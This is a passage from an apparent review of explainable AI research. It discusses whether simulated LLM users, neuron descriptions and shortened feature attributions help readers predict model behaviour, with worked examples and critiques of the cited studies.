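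*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested whether the reasons that chatbots write for their answers help a simulated user, GPT-5-mini, more than feature attributions do. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini received the passage, the first question and the tested model's answer, and then predicted the model's answer to the second question. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation of the first answer added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

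| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most important word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A sentence was far more useful in an attribution than a word, although each counts as one item, so counting items would be a poor way to compare these explanations. Attributions rewritten in more fluent wording did much worse than a plain template that quoted the sentence.

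Longer explanations helped this simulated user. When the researchers quoted the top three sentences instead of one, the average gain rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Explanations that combined sentences with important words showed no such increase. Three sentences is still a short explanation, and no people took the test, so the result doesn't show when a human reader would stop benefiting from added length.

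Step-by-step reasoning gave the largest gains, but most of the benefit may have come from information about the passage rather than about the model being predicted. When GPT-5-mini read Llama's reasoning and predicted the other two models' answers, its accuracy rose by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 points when it read those models' own reasoning.

### Checking simulated users against people

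In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the same two researchers gave similar questions to language models and to 28 people. Participants saw a "robot's" answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without the robot's explanation and then with it.

People's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Strong language models gained about 15 points, and weak ones about 30. On the questions that people had also answered, a language model's answers matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Explanations did not increase this agreement.

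The difference in gains is probably somewhat exaggerated. The human test covered only explanations from GPT-4, while the averages for the language models covered explanations from three systems. People also had to guess every time, whereas the language models could decline to answer. The weaker model scored 40.5 percent on one set of yes-or-no questions before it saw explanations, which suggests that refusals counted as errors. Some of its later gain may therefore come from declining less often.

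People's average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy justified. Simulated users can show a similar pattern. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a forward simulation test in which two language models chose among four size categories, given progressively more information in their prompts. Their average confidence rose from 3.3 without an explanation to 3.9 with the fullest one, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. It stayed between 36 and 42 percent, below the 48 percent that always choosing "medium" would have scored.

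No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people and simulated users the same explanations at several lengths. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell how much to discount a simulated user's score for a long explanation.

### Predicting neurons one at a time

Researchers also use simulated users to check explanations far longer than any that people have been tested on. A neuron in a language model produces a number, called its activation, for each word or part of a word in a text. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model.

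GPT-4 wrote each description from excerpts that strongly activated the neuron. Then, as the simulated user, it read the description and predicted the neuron's activations on new excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations for four words were 0, 0, 5 and 0, and GPT-4 predicted 0, 0, 10 and 0, the score would be a perfect 1, because correlation ignores differences in scale.

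*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 wrote high-scoring descriptions of more than 1,000 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. But OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement (reposted by AI Singapore in 2024) that the vast majority of them scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people.

A high score may not mean a person would understand the description. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that if one model both writes and reads the descriptions, it could use a private code or misunderstand a concept the same way both times. The paper recommends using different models for the two jobs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions by checking whether a neuron responded to all texts that fit its description and to no others. Even the descriptions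 with the highest confidence had high error rates.

Later work extends the method to latent dimensions that are meant to be easier to describe than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced ways to score such descriptions that need less compute, including one that measures how changing a dimension affects the model's output. *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses the approach of Bills and colleagues, scoring a description by the correlation between a single neuron's predicted and real activations.

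In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether thousands of descriptions work together. They replaced part of one layer in a small language model with a network that had 32,768 latent dimensions, only 32 of which were active at a time. They then had another language model predict every activation from descriptions of the dimensions, and fed the predictions back into the small model. With good enough descriptions, the small model would have worked almost as well as before, but it predicted text about as badly as if they had set the network's output to zero.

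The main problem was false alarms. Suppose a simulated user recognizes every active dimension and wrongly marks only 1 percent of the inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive cases, it would be right 99.5 percent of the time. But across the whole network it would produce

0.01 × (32,768 − 32) ≈ 327 false activations

for only 32 real ones. In the experiment, it wrongly marked about 20 percent of inactive dimensions, or more than 6,500 at a time. Paulo and Belrose kept only the 32 strongest predictions and adjusted their sizes, but this also removed many correct ones. They conclude that the descriptions need more detail, especially about when a dimension is not active.

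Reading every description would be impractical for a person. In the photograph study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people given 32 concepts spent about 1.4 seconds on each. At that rate, checking 32,768 descriptions would take nearly 13 hours for one word of text. Software could measure the activations directly and show only the 32 active dimensions, which would take about 45 seconds to check. The reader would then have to work out what the 32 do together, which a test of single neurons doesn't measure. Ross and colleagues found that even with five dimensions, questions about one dimension at a time failed to show which model people could control.

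## What shortening an explanation gains and loses

A display that shows only the 32 active dimensions out of 32,768 is a shortened explanation. It loses nothing if the other dimensions really are inactive. In most explanations, the omitted parts contribute something, and whether the reader needs them depends on how the explanation was shortened and what question the reader has to answer.

### Three ways to shorten one explanation

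Suppose a model decides on loans by adding up ten contributions and approves an application if the total is above zero. For one applicant, the feature attribution is:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | +0.9 |
| Existing debt | −0.7 |
| Years in current job | +0.5 |
| Recent credit applications | −0.3 |
| Missed payments | −0.3 |
| Size of loan | −0.2 |
| Length of credit history | −0.2 |
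| Number of credit cards | −0.1 |
| Length of loan | −0.1 |
| Savings | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **−0.4** |

The model refuses the loan.

The simplest way to shorten the list is to drop small terms. If the software keeps only the three largest, the reader sees 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.5 = +0.7 and predicts an approval. None of the seven omitted terms is larger than 0.3, but six of them count against the applicant, and together they come to −1.1. The running total doesn't turn negative until the sixth feature on the list.

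Software can check for such a reversal because it has the full list. It can also add the line "seven other features: −1.1", which restores the exact total. The reader can then predict this decision, but still can't tell what would happen if the applicant had never missed a payment. The software could instead pick three features that give the right answer, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, which add up to −0.1. But that list leaves out years in the current job, which contributed more than missed payments did, so the reader gets a false idea of what the model relies on.

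A cut of this kind does little harm when a few contributions dominate, as the earlier calculation of partial sums showed.

A developer can also penalize complexity while fitting a simpler model, instead of cutting the full one afterward. The software then minimizes

error + λ × complexity

where complexity might be the number of features, and λ sets how much it counts. The remaining features can partly make up for the missing ones. Suppose a model's output is 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Dropping *b* leaves 2*a*, which is off by *b*, an error with variance 1. Refitting with *a* alone gives 2.8*a*, because *a* carries information about *b*, and the error variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

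The refitted version is better for forward simulation but can be worse for counterfactual simulation. If *a* rises by 1 while *b* stays the same, the model's output rises by 2, but a reader who trusts the refitted weight will expect it to rise by 2.8.

The third method is to group features into meaningful units. In the loan example, income, job and savings could form "ability to repay" (+1.5), existing debt and the size and length of the loan could form "debt" (−1.0), and the other four features could form "credit record" (−0.9). These three numbers give the exact total of −0.4. But the reader loses the detail inside each group, which can include large contributions that cancel out. A group made up of +2 and −2 shows a contribution of 0, the same as a group the model ignores.

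In *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data*, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) group features before computing the attribution. Their method describes an image by a small set of meaningful latent dimensions and divides the model's output among those instead of among thousands of pixels. Their evidence comes from synthetic data and image classifiers. The slider experiment by Ross and colleagues gives some reason to think people would benefit, since participants did far better with ten structured dimensions than with ten tangled ones. However, those participants were rebuilding pictures, not reading attributions.

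In a table, a group can also be a prototypical part, a typical combination of a few values that the model compares with each new case, such as "high income and little debt". A banker may read that combination as a single chunk. The 2026 review *Overlooked and Underutilized* still lists how explanation size affects readers of such examples as a question for future studies.

### Trading curves for weights

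In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) used a penalty to shorten explanations and tested the results on people. They started from a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. A model with twelve wavy curves can be accurate but tiring to read. A sparse linear model is easy to read because it has only one weight for each of a few features, but it is less accurate. COGAM is meant to produce a model between these two.

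The fitting procedure minimizes

Σ (*y* − Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*))² + λ Σ ∫ *fᵢ*″(*t*)² d*t*

The first part is the squared error between the actual outcomes *y* and the sum of the curves *fᵢ*. The second part grows as the curves bend more sharply, so a larger λ gives smoother curves. The software also tries many combinations in which some curves become straight lines and others are removed. It first removes the features that are least informative about the outcome, and first straightens those whose relationship with the outcome is closest to a line. Readers see the remaining curves as line graphs and the straight relationships as a lollipop chart, where the position of the dot on each stalk shows the feature's weight.

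Abdul and colleagues measured the length of these explanations in visual chunks. In a curve, each stretch between turning points is one chunk, so a line that goes up, down, up and down again has four. Their measure of cognitive load is

load = curve chunks + α × straight-line graphs + β × lollipops

To find α and β, they timed 305 people who each studied one of 27 explanations with four, eight or twelve features. The participants knew they would have to remember the explanation, so the time covers memorizing as well as reading. The fitted relationship was

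log(time) = 0.039 × curve chunks + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.048 × lollipops + other terms

If the logarithm is natural, each extra item of these kinds adds about 4, 7 and 5 percent to the time, respectively. A typical curve in the study had between three and four chunks, so it adds about 14 percent, nearly three times as much as a lollipop.

The calibration seems to contain an error. Dividing by 0.039 gives the published α of 1.8, but it gives a β of about 1.2, not the published 0.686. The published β is close to the ratio between a lollipop and a straight-line graph, so the researchers may have divided by the wrong number. More seriously, the underlying regression counted curves and chunks separately, and the coefficient for chunks was negative (−0.073, against +0.385 for each curve). Among explanations with the same number of curves, those with more chunks had slightly shorter times.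 The chunk count has a positive weight in the final formula only because explanations with more curves also had more chunks. The experiment therefore supports counting curves much better than counting chunks.

Abdul and colleagues then compared load with accuracy on four datasets. Accuracy meant how well the explanation predicted the real outcome, such as a house price, rather than how well it matched another model. On two datasets, COGAM produced versions about as accurate as the full set of curves and about as light as the sparse linear model. On a third, each reduction in load also reduced accuracy somewhat. On the fourth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the curves, so reducing load didn't require giving up accuracy.

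In the main study, 398 people each saw one of three explanations of Boston house prices: the sparse linear model, the full curves or a COGAM mixture. (The group sizes in the paper add up to 381.) After studying the explanation, they redrew its curves and reset its weights from memory. They then got the explanation back and answered questions about how much the predicted price would change if one factor changed.

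People read the mixture as quickly as the sparse linear model, and both faster than the full curves (*p* = 0.0043). They also remembered both better than the full curves (*p* < 0.0001). One person who had studied the full curves said some of them looked hardly different from random noise. But on the questions about changes, people with the full curves made the smallest errors, followed by those with the mixture and then those with the sparse linear model (*p* < 0.0001).

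This reversal has more to do with arithmetic than with missing information. A shorter explanation can be easier to learn but harder to use, because the reader has to do more of the calculation. A reader can compare the heights of two points on a curve, but has to multiply the weight shown by a lollipop by the change. One participant complained that the multipliers left "a large portion of the math" to the reader. People with a table of weights had similar trouble with the counterfactual questions in *Rules or Weights?*.

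It isn't clear which explanation people found easiest to understand. The paper's statistical test favors the sparse linear model and the mixture, but the summary lists the sparse linear model as the hardest. Ratings of mental effort did not differ between explanations.

### Which details a question needs

A way of shortening an explanation that helps people answer one question can badly hurt their answers to another. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of feature attribution. The faithful one matched the model as closely as possible around each case. The sparse one had only two weights. The robust one hardly changed between similar cases, and in this study it was the same for every case. The fourth was both sparse and robust.

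Like SimEvals, their method begins with simulated users, which are small decision trees that learn from ten examples. In a forward-simulation task, one version could add up all the contributions, while the other could add only the two largest, to represent a person with little time. The researchers picked four situations in which the simulated users' results differed by explanation, then tested those with people.

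Of the 287 people recruited, the 156 who passed comprehension checks were kept. Participants treated imaginary aliens using explanations presented as advice from an "alien researcher". Each person received one kind of explanation, studied ten cases with the correct answers, and then answered 30 questions. In the forward-simulation task, they said whether an alien was healthy. In the counterfactual task, they said whether a risk score would go up or down after one measurement changed. In the forbidden-feature task, they judged whether a doctor had used a trait the rules did not allow.

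| Task | Weights shown (sparse / faithful) | Best for simulated users | Result among all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | 2 / 9 or 10 | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Counterfactual | 2 / 6 | Robust | Robust beat only sparse |
| Forward, no time pressure | 2 / about 4 | Sparse and faithful | Faithful beat only sparse-and-robust |
| Forward, time pressure | 2 / about 4 | Sparse | No significant differences |

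The forbidden-feature result is the strongest (*p* < 0.01 for each comparison). It arises because the model often gave the forbidden trait a weight as small as 0.05, which becomes zero when the explanation keeps only the two largest weights. The reader then sees the zero and concludes that the doctor followed the rules. One participant stopped trusting the advice after noticing that it gave the forbidden trait a zero even in the training examples where the doctor had broken the rules.

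The evidence that people do better with sparse explanations under time pressure is much weaker. Simulated users did better with them, but human participants as a whole did not. Nofshin and colleagues also analyzed the better-scoring half of each group separately, and a significant advantage for sparse over faithful explanations (*p* < 0.01) appears to come from that half, which is about five people given the median group size of ten. Without time pressure, the researchers found no difference between sparse and faithful explanations, but the groups were too small to show that the two were equally good.

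Even a clear advantage for the short explanation would have been little evidence about what is lost by leaving weights out. In the forward-simulation task, the model needed so few weights that the short explanation was already faithful. To create a longer one, the researchers added weights of 0.6 and −0.6 to features that had none, while keeping the predictions nearly the same. The long version disagreed with the model on about 7 percent of cases and the short one on about 4 percent, so readers of the long version had more to add up with no gain in faithfulness. In the forbidden-feature task, by contrast, the two-weight explanation disagreed with the model on about 45 percent of cases, compared with 5 percent for the faithful one.

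For each measurement, the model had a steady upward or downward trend with small ripples on top. Faithful explanations followed the ripples, while robust ones gave the trend, which people need to judge the larger changes in the counterfactual test. But many people with robust explanations did well on that test without using them, by working out rules from the training cases, such as "a faster pulse lowers the risk". The researchers suggest that unchanging advice is easy to ignore, which leaves people free to study the cases.

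The researchers chose some of the 30 test questions because simulated users had answered them correctly when given the explanation expected to be best and incorrectly when given the others. Choosing questions this way makes a real difference easier to detect, but also makes it look larger than it would be on ordinary cases.

### How much inaccuracy readers can tolerate

Shortening an explanation usually makes it less faithful, so it matters how quickly people's understanding suffers as accuracy falls. Baer and colleagues tested this most directly in their 2026 heatmap experiment, in which the highlighted region overlapped the right part of the curve by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent.

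| Comparison | Change in simulation accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 |
| 70% against 85% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 |
| 55% against 70% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 |
| 70% against 100% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 |

The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of 0.10, or two more mistakes in 20 trials, would be meaningful. For the step from 100 to 85 percent, the data neither rule out a loss that large nor show that there was any loss. They do rule out a loss that large for the step from 70 to 55 percent.

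Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 percent overlap, but the flat part has a simpler explanation. Average accuracy at 70 percent was already 0.54, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, so it could hardly fall further. Accuracy dropped by similar amounts in the two steps down to 70 percent, which fits a steady decline to chance as well as it fits a threshold.

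Average scores fell mainly because fewer people worked out what the AI was doing when the heatmaps were poor. Nobody in the 70 and 55 percent overlap groups scored above 0.75, while both groups with more accurate heatmaps had high scorers. When asked to describe the AI's rule, 14 of 51 people with perfect heatmaps and 17 of 51 with 85 percent overlap named the peaks and valleys, compared with only 4 of 50 and 2 of 48 in the other two groups. During training, only the group with perfect heatmaps had an average reliably above chance, which it reached by the seventh trial.

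These numbers don't directly show how far an explanation can be shortened, because a displaced heatmap highlights the wrong place, while a top-three list is still correct about the three features it includes. The heatmaps were also all the same size, so the groups that saw less accurate ones didn't get a simpler explanation.

The experiment also did not test the scores that developers usually compute for faithfulness. Many of those scores come from deleting the features an explanation marks as important and measuring how much the model's output changes. Baer and colleagues set the overlap themselves because such scores depend on how the deletion works and can disagree with one another. The evidence on computed scores comes from older comparisons of existing heatmap methods. Colin and colleagues (2022) found no clear link between these scores and simulation accuracy, and on some images higher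 scores went with lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between computed scores and how well people and an AI classified images together. The methods in these studies differed in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, so the studies could have missed a real benefit of faithfulness. If shortening an explanation lowers its faithfulness score by a few points, developers currently have no good way to predict how that will affect readers.

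### Entropy as a measure of length

Counting features treats a contribution of 0.9 and one of 0.01 as equally long. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2021), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure complexity by entropy instead. If *aᵢ* is the contribution of feature *i*, its share of the total size is

*pᵢ* = |*aᵢ*| ÷ Σ |*aⱼ*|

and the complexity is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

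The entropy *H* is 0 when one feature has all the weight and log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits when ten features have equal weight. In the loan example, the sizes of the contributions add up to 3.4, so income has a share of 0.9 ÷ 3.4 = 0.26, and all ten shares together give *H* = 2.93 bits. Since 2^2.93 is about 7.6, the list is as spread out as 7.6 equal contributions. The top-three version has *H* = 1.55 bits, which corresponds to 2.9 equal contributions.

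A list with low entropy has most of its weight in a few features, so someone who reads only those misses little. But entropy doesn't depend on the signs of the contributions. If all ten contributions to the loan decision were positive, the entropy would still be 2.93 bits, yet the top three would always give the right answer. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the features interact or whether the reader knows what their names mean.

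The link between an explanation's entropy and how well people understand it is mostly an assumption. The closest evidence from people is a study by Colin and colleagues that compared heatmaps by compressed file size, which, like entropy, is larger for less predictable patterns. The results were mixed. A better test would give people attributions with the same number of features and the same answer but different entropies, and measure both how long people take and how accurately they simulate the model.

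### How short an accurate explanation can be

Some models can't be shortened much without large errors. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) analyzes this limit mathematically. It treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model, and measures the explanation's complexity as its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the function's outputs.

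If the shortest program for the explanation is shorter than the shortest program for the model, the explanation and the model must differ on at least one input, because otherwise the explanation's program would also be a program for the model. But they might differ on very few inputs. A model that follows a simple rule with a thousand memorized exceptions among a billion cases needs a long program, but the rule alone matches the model in 99.9999 percent of them. This weakens Rao's conclusion that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read and negligible error. His proof concerns the worst error on any input, and an explanation can be badly wrong on a few inputs and still have a negligible average error.

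His result about dimensions assumes that the model's output changes gradually. If two inputs are a distance *r* apart, the outputs differ by at most *Lr* for some fixed number *L*. One way to explain such a model is to divide the inputs into small boxes and give one output for each box. If the boxes are small enough, no output is off by more than a chosen error δ. With ten boxes along each side, the explanation has 100 boxes for two features and ten billion for ten.

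Real data rarely fill the whole space. Floor area, number of rooms and maintenance fee tend to rise together, so apartments may lie near a thin sheet within the space of all thirty features. The dimension of that sheet is the data's intrinsic dimension. Rao uses the box-counting dimension *d*_B, which is the number for which covering the data with boxes of side ε takes about (1/ε) to the power *d*_B boxes. He shows that an explanation with average error δ needs a complexity of at most about

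(1/δ)^*d*_B × log(1/δ)

up to a constant factor. For data with 1,000 features that lie on a ten-dimensional sheet, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

The formula gives an upper limit on how long an explanation has to be, so a shorter one may be enough. A linear model with 1,000 features needs only 1,001 numbers, whatever the dimension of the data. Rao also states a lower limit for every model whose output changes gradually, but it can't be right as stated. A model that gives the same output for every input meets his conditions, and one short sentence explains it perfectly.

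Some gradual models do need very long explanations, though this is a weaker statement. Suppose *L* = 1 and each of *d* features ranges from 0 to 1. Dividing each range into four equal parts makes 4^*d* boxes. In the middle of each box, the output can either rise to +0.125 or dip to −0.125, which gives 2^(4^*d*) possible models. Any two of them differ by 0.25 somewhere, so no single explanation can be within 0.1 of both. Because there are fewer than 2^*N* programs shorter than *N* bits, at least one of the models needs an explanation of 4^*d* bits or more. That is 16 bits for two features and over a million for ten.

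Rao argues that explaining a model near one input avoids this growth, which would justify methods such as LIME. This is true if the region is so small that the output hardly changes within it. For larger regions, he relies on a program that looks up the right output for each part of the region, but he doesn't count the space needed to store those outputs. A small region can contain the same rises and dips if they are small and close together, so a local explanation may also have to be long.

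When an explanation is short because the data lie on a thin sheet, its error is guaranteed to be small only on average and only for typical data. The apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet is far from the sheet, and so are many of the changed inputs in a counterfactual test. A person could predict the model well on ordinary apartments and have no basis for predicting it on unusual ones.

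Program length also differs from how hard something is for people to use. A few lines of code can generate random-looking numbers that nobody could predict in their head, while a list of the world's capitals takes a longer program but is easy to use. The theorems concern what an explanation can contain, and no experiment has tied their measure to reading time or simulation accuracy.

### Short explanations that readers misinterpret

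A reader can also misinterpret a single number. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that explanations are statistics. An average reduces a large dataset to one number, and a feature attribution reduces a complicated function to a short list. Both are useful only if people know which question they answer.

People misread even simple statistics. A *p*-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no effect, but many people, including scientists, mistake it for the probability that there is no effect. Feature attributions are harder to interpret, because different methods meant to show which features are important give different results for the same prediction, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

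People often overlook that a feature can have a contribution of zero even when the model uses it. Suppose a model approves applicants based only on whether they earn more than $50,000. For someone who earns $90,000, a slightly higher or lower income wouldn't change the decision, so a method that measures the effect of small changes gives income a score of zero. A method that compares the applicant with an average one may give income a large positive score. If software drops all terms near zero, the first method's explanation loses the only feature the model uses.

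Bordt and colleagues offer arguments and examples but no experiment of their own. The furniture study by Chen, Johnson and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence. Many of its pilot participants misunderstood what a positive score meant, and showing them fewer scores would not have corrected that mistake.

Some kinds of explanation have a clear meaning from the start. A counterfactual explanation such as "the bank would have approved a loan of $8,000" shows what would have to change, and readers can see that it doesn't cover other applicants. The curves of an additive model answer a wider set of questions, including how the prediction would respond to a change in one feature, but they can't show whether the model will treat a disadvantaged group unfairly once it is in use. Bordt and colleagues recommend measuring fairness directly for that, and want researchers to say which question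 each explanation method is supposed to answer.

They also expect most explanations to help mainly experts, much as statistics do. The screening in the COGAM study gives this some support. Only 398 of the 1,858 people who started the main study passed its test of reading line graphs and lollipop charts, and Abdul and colleagues concluded that most laypeople lack the skills to use such explanations well. The study's results on short and long explanations come only from the roughly one in five who passed.
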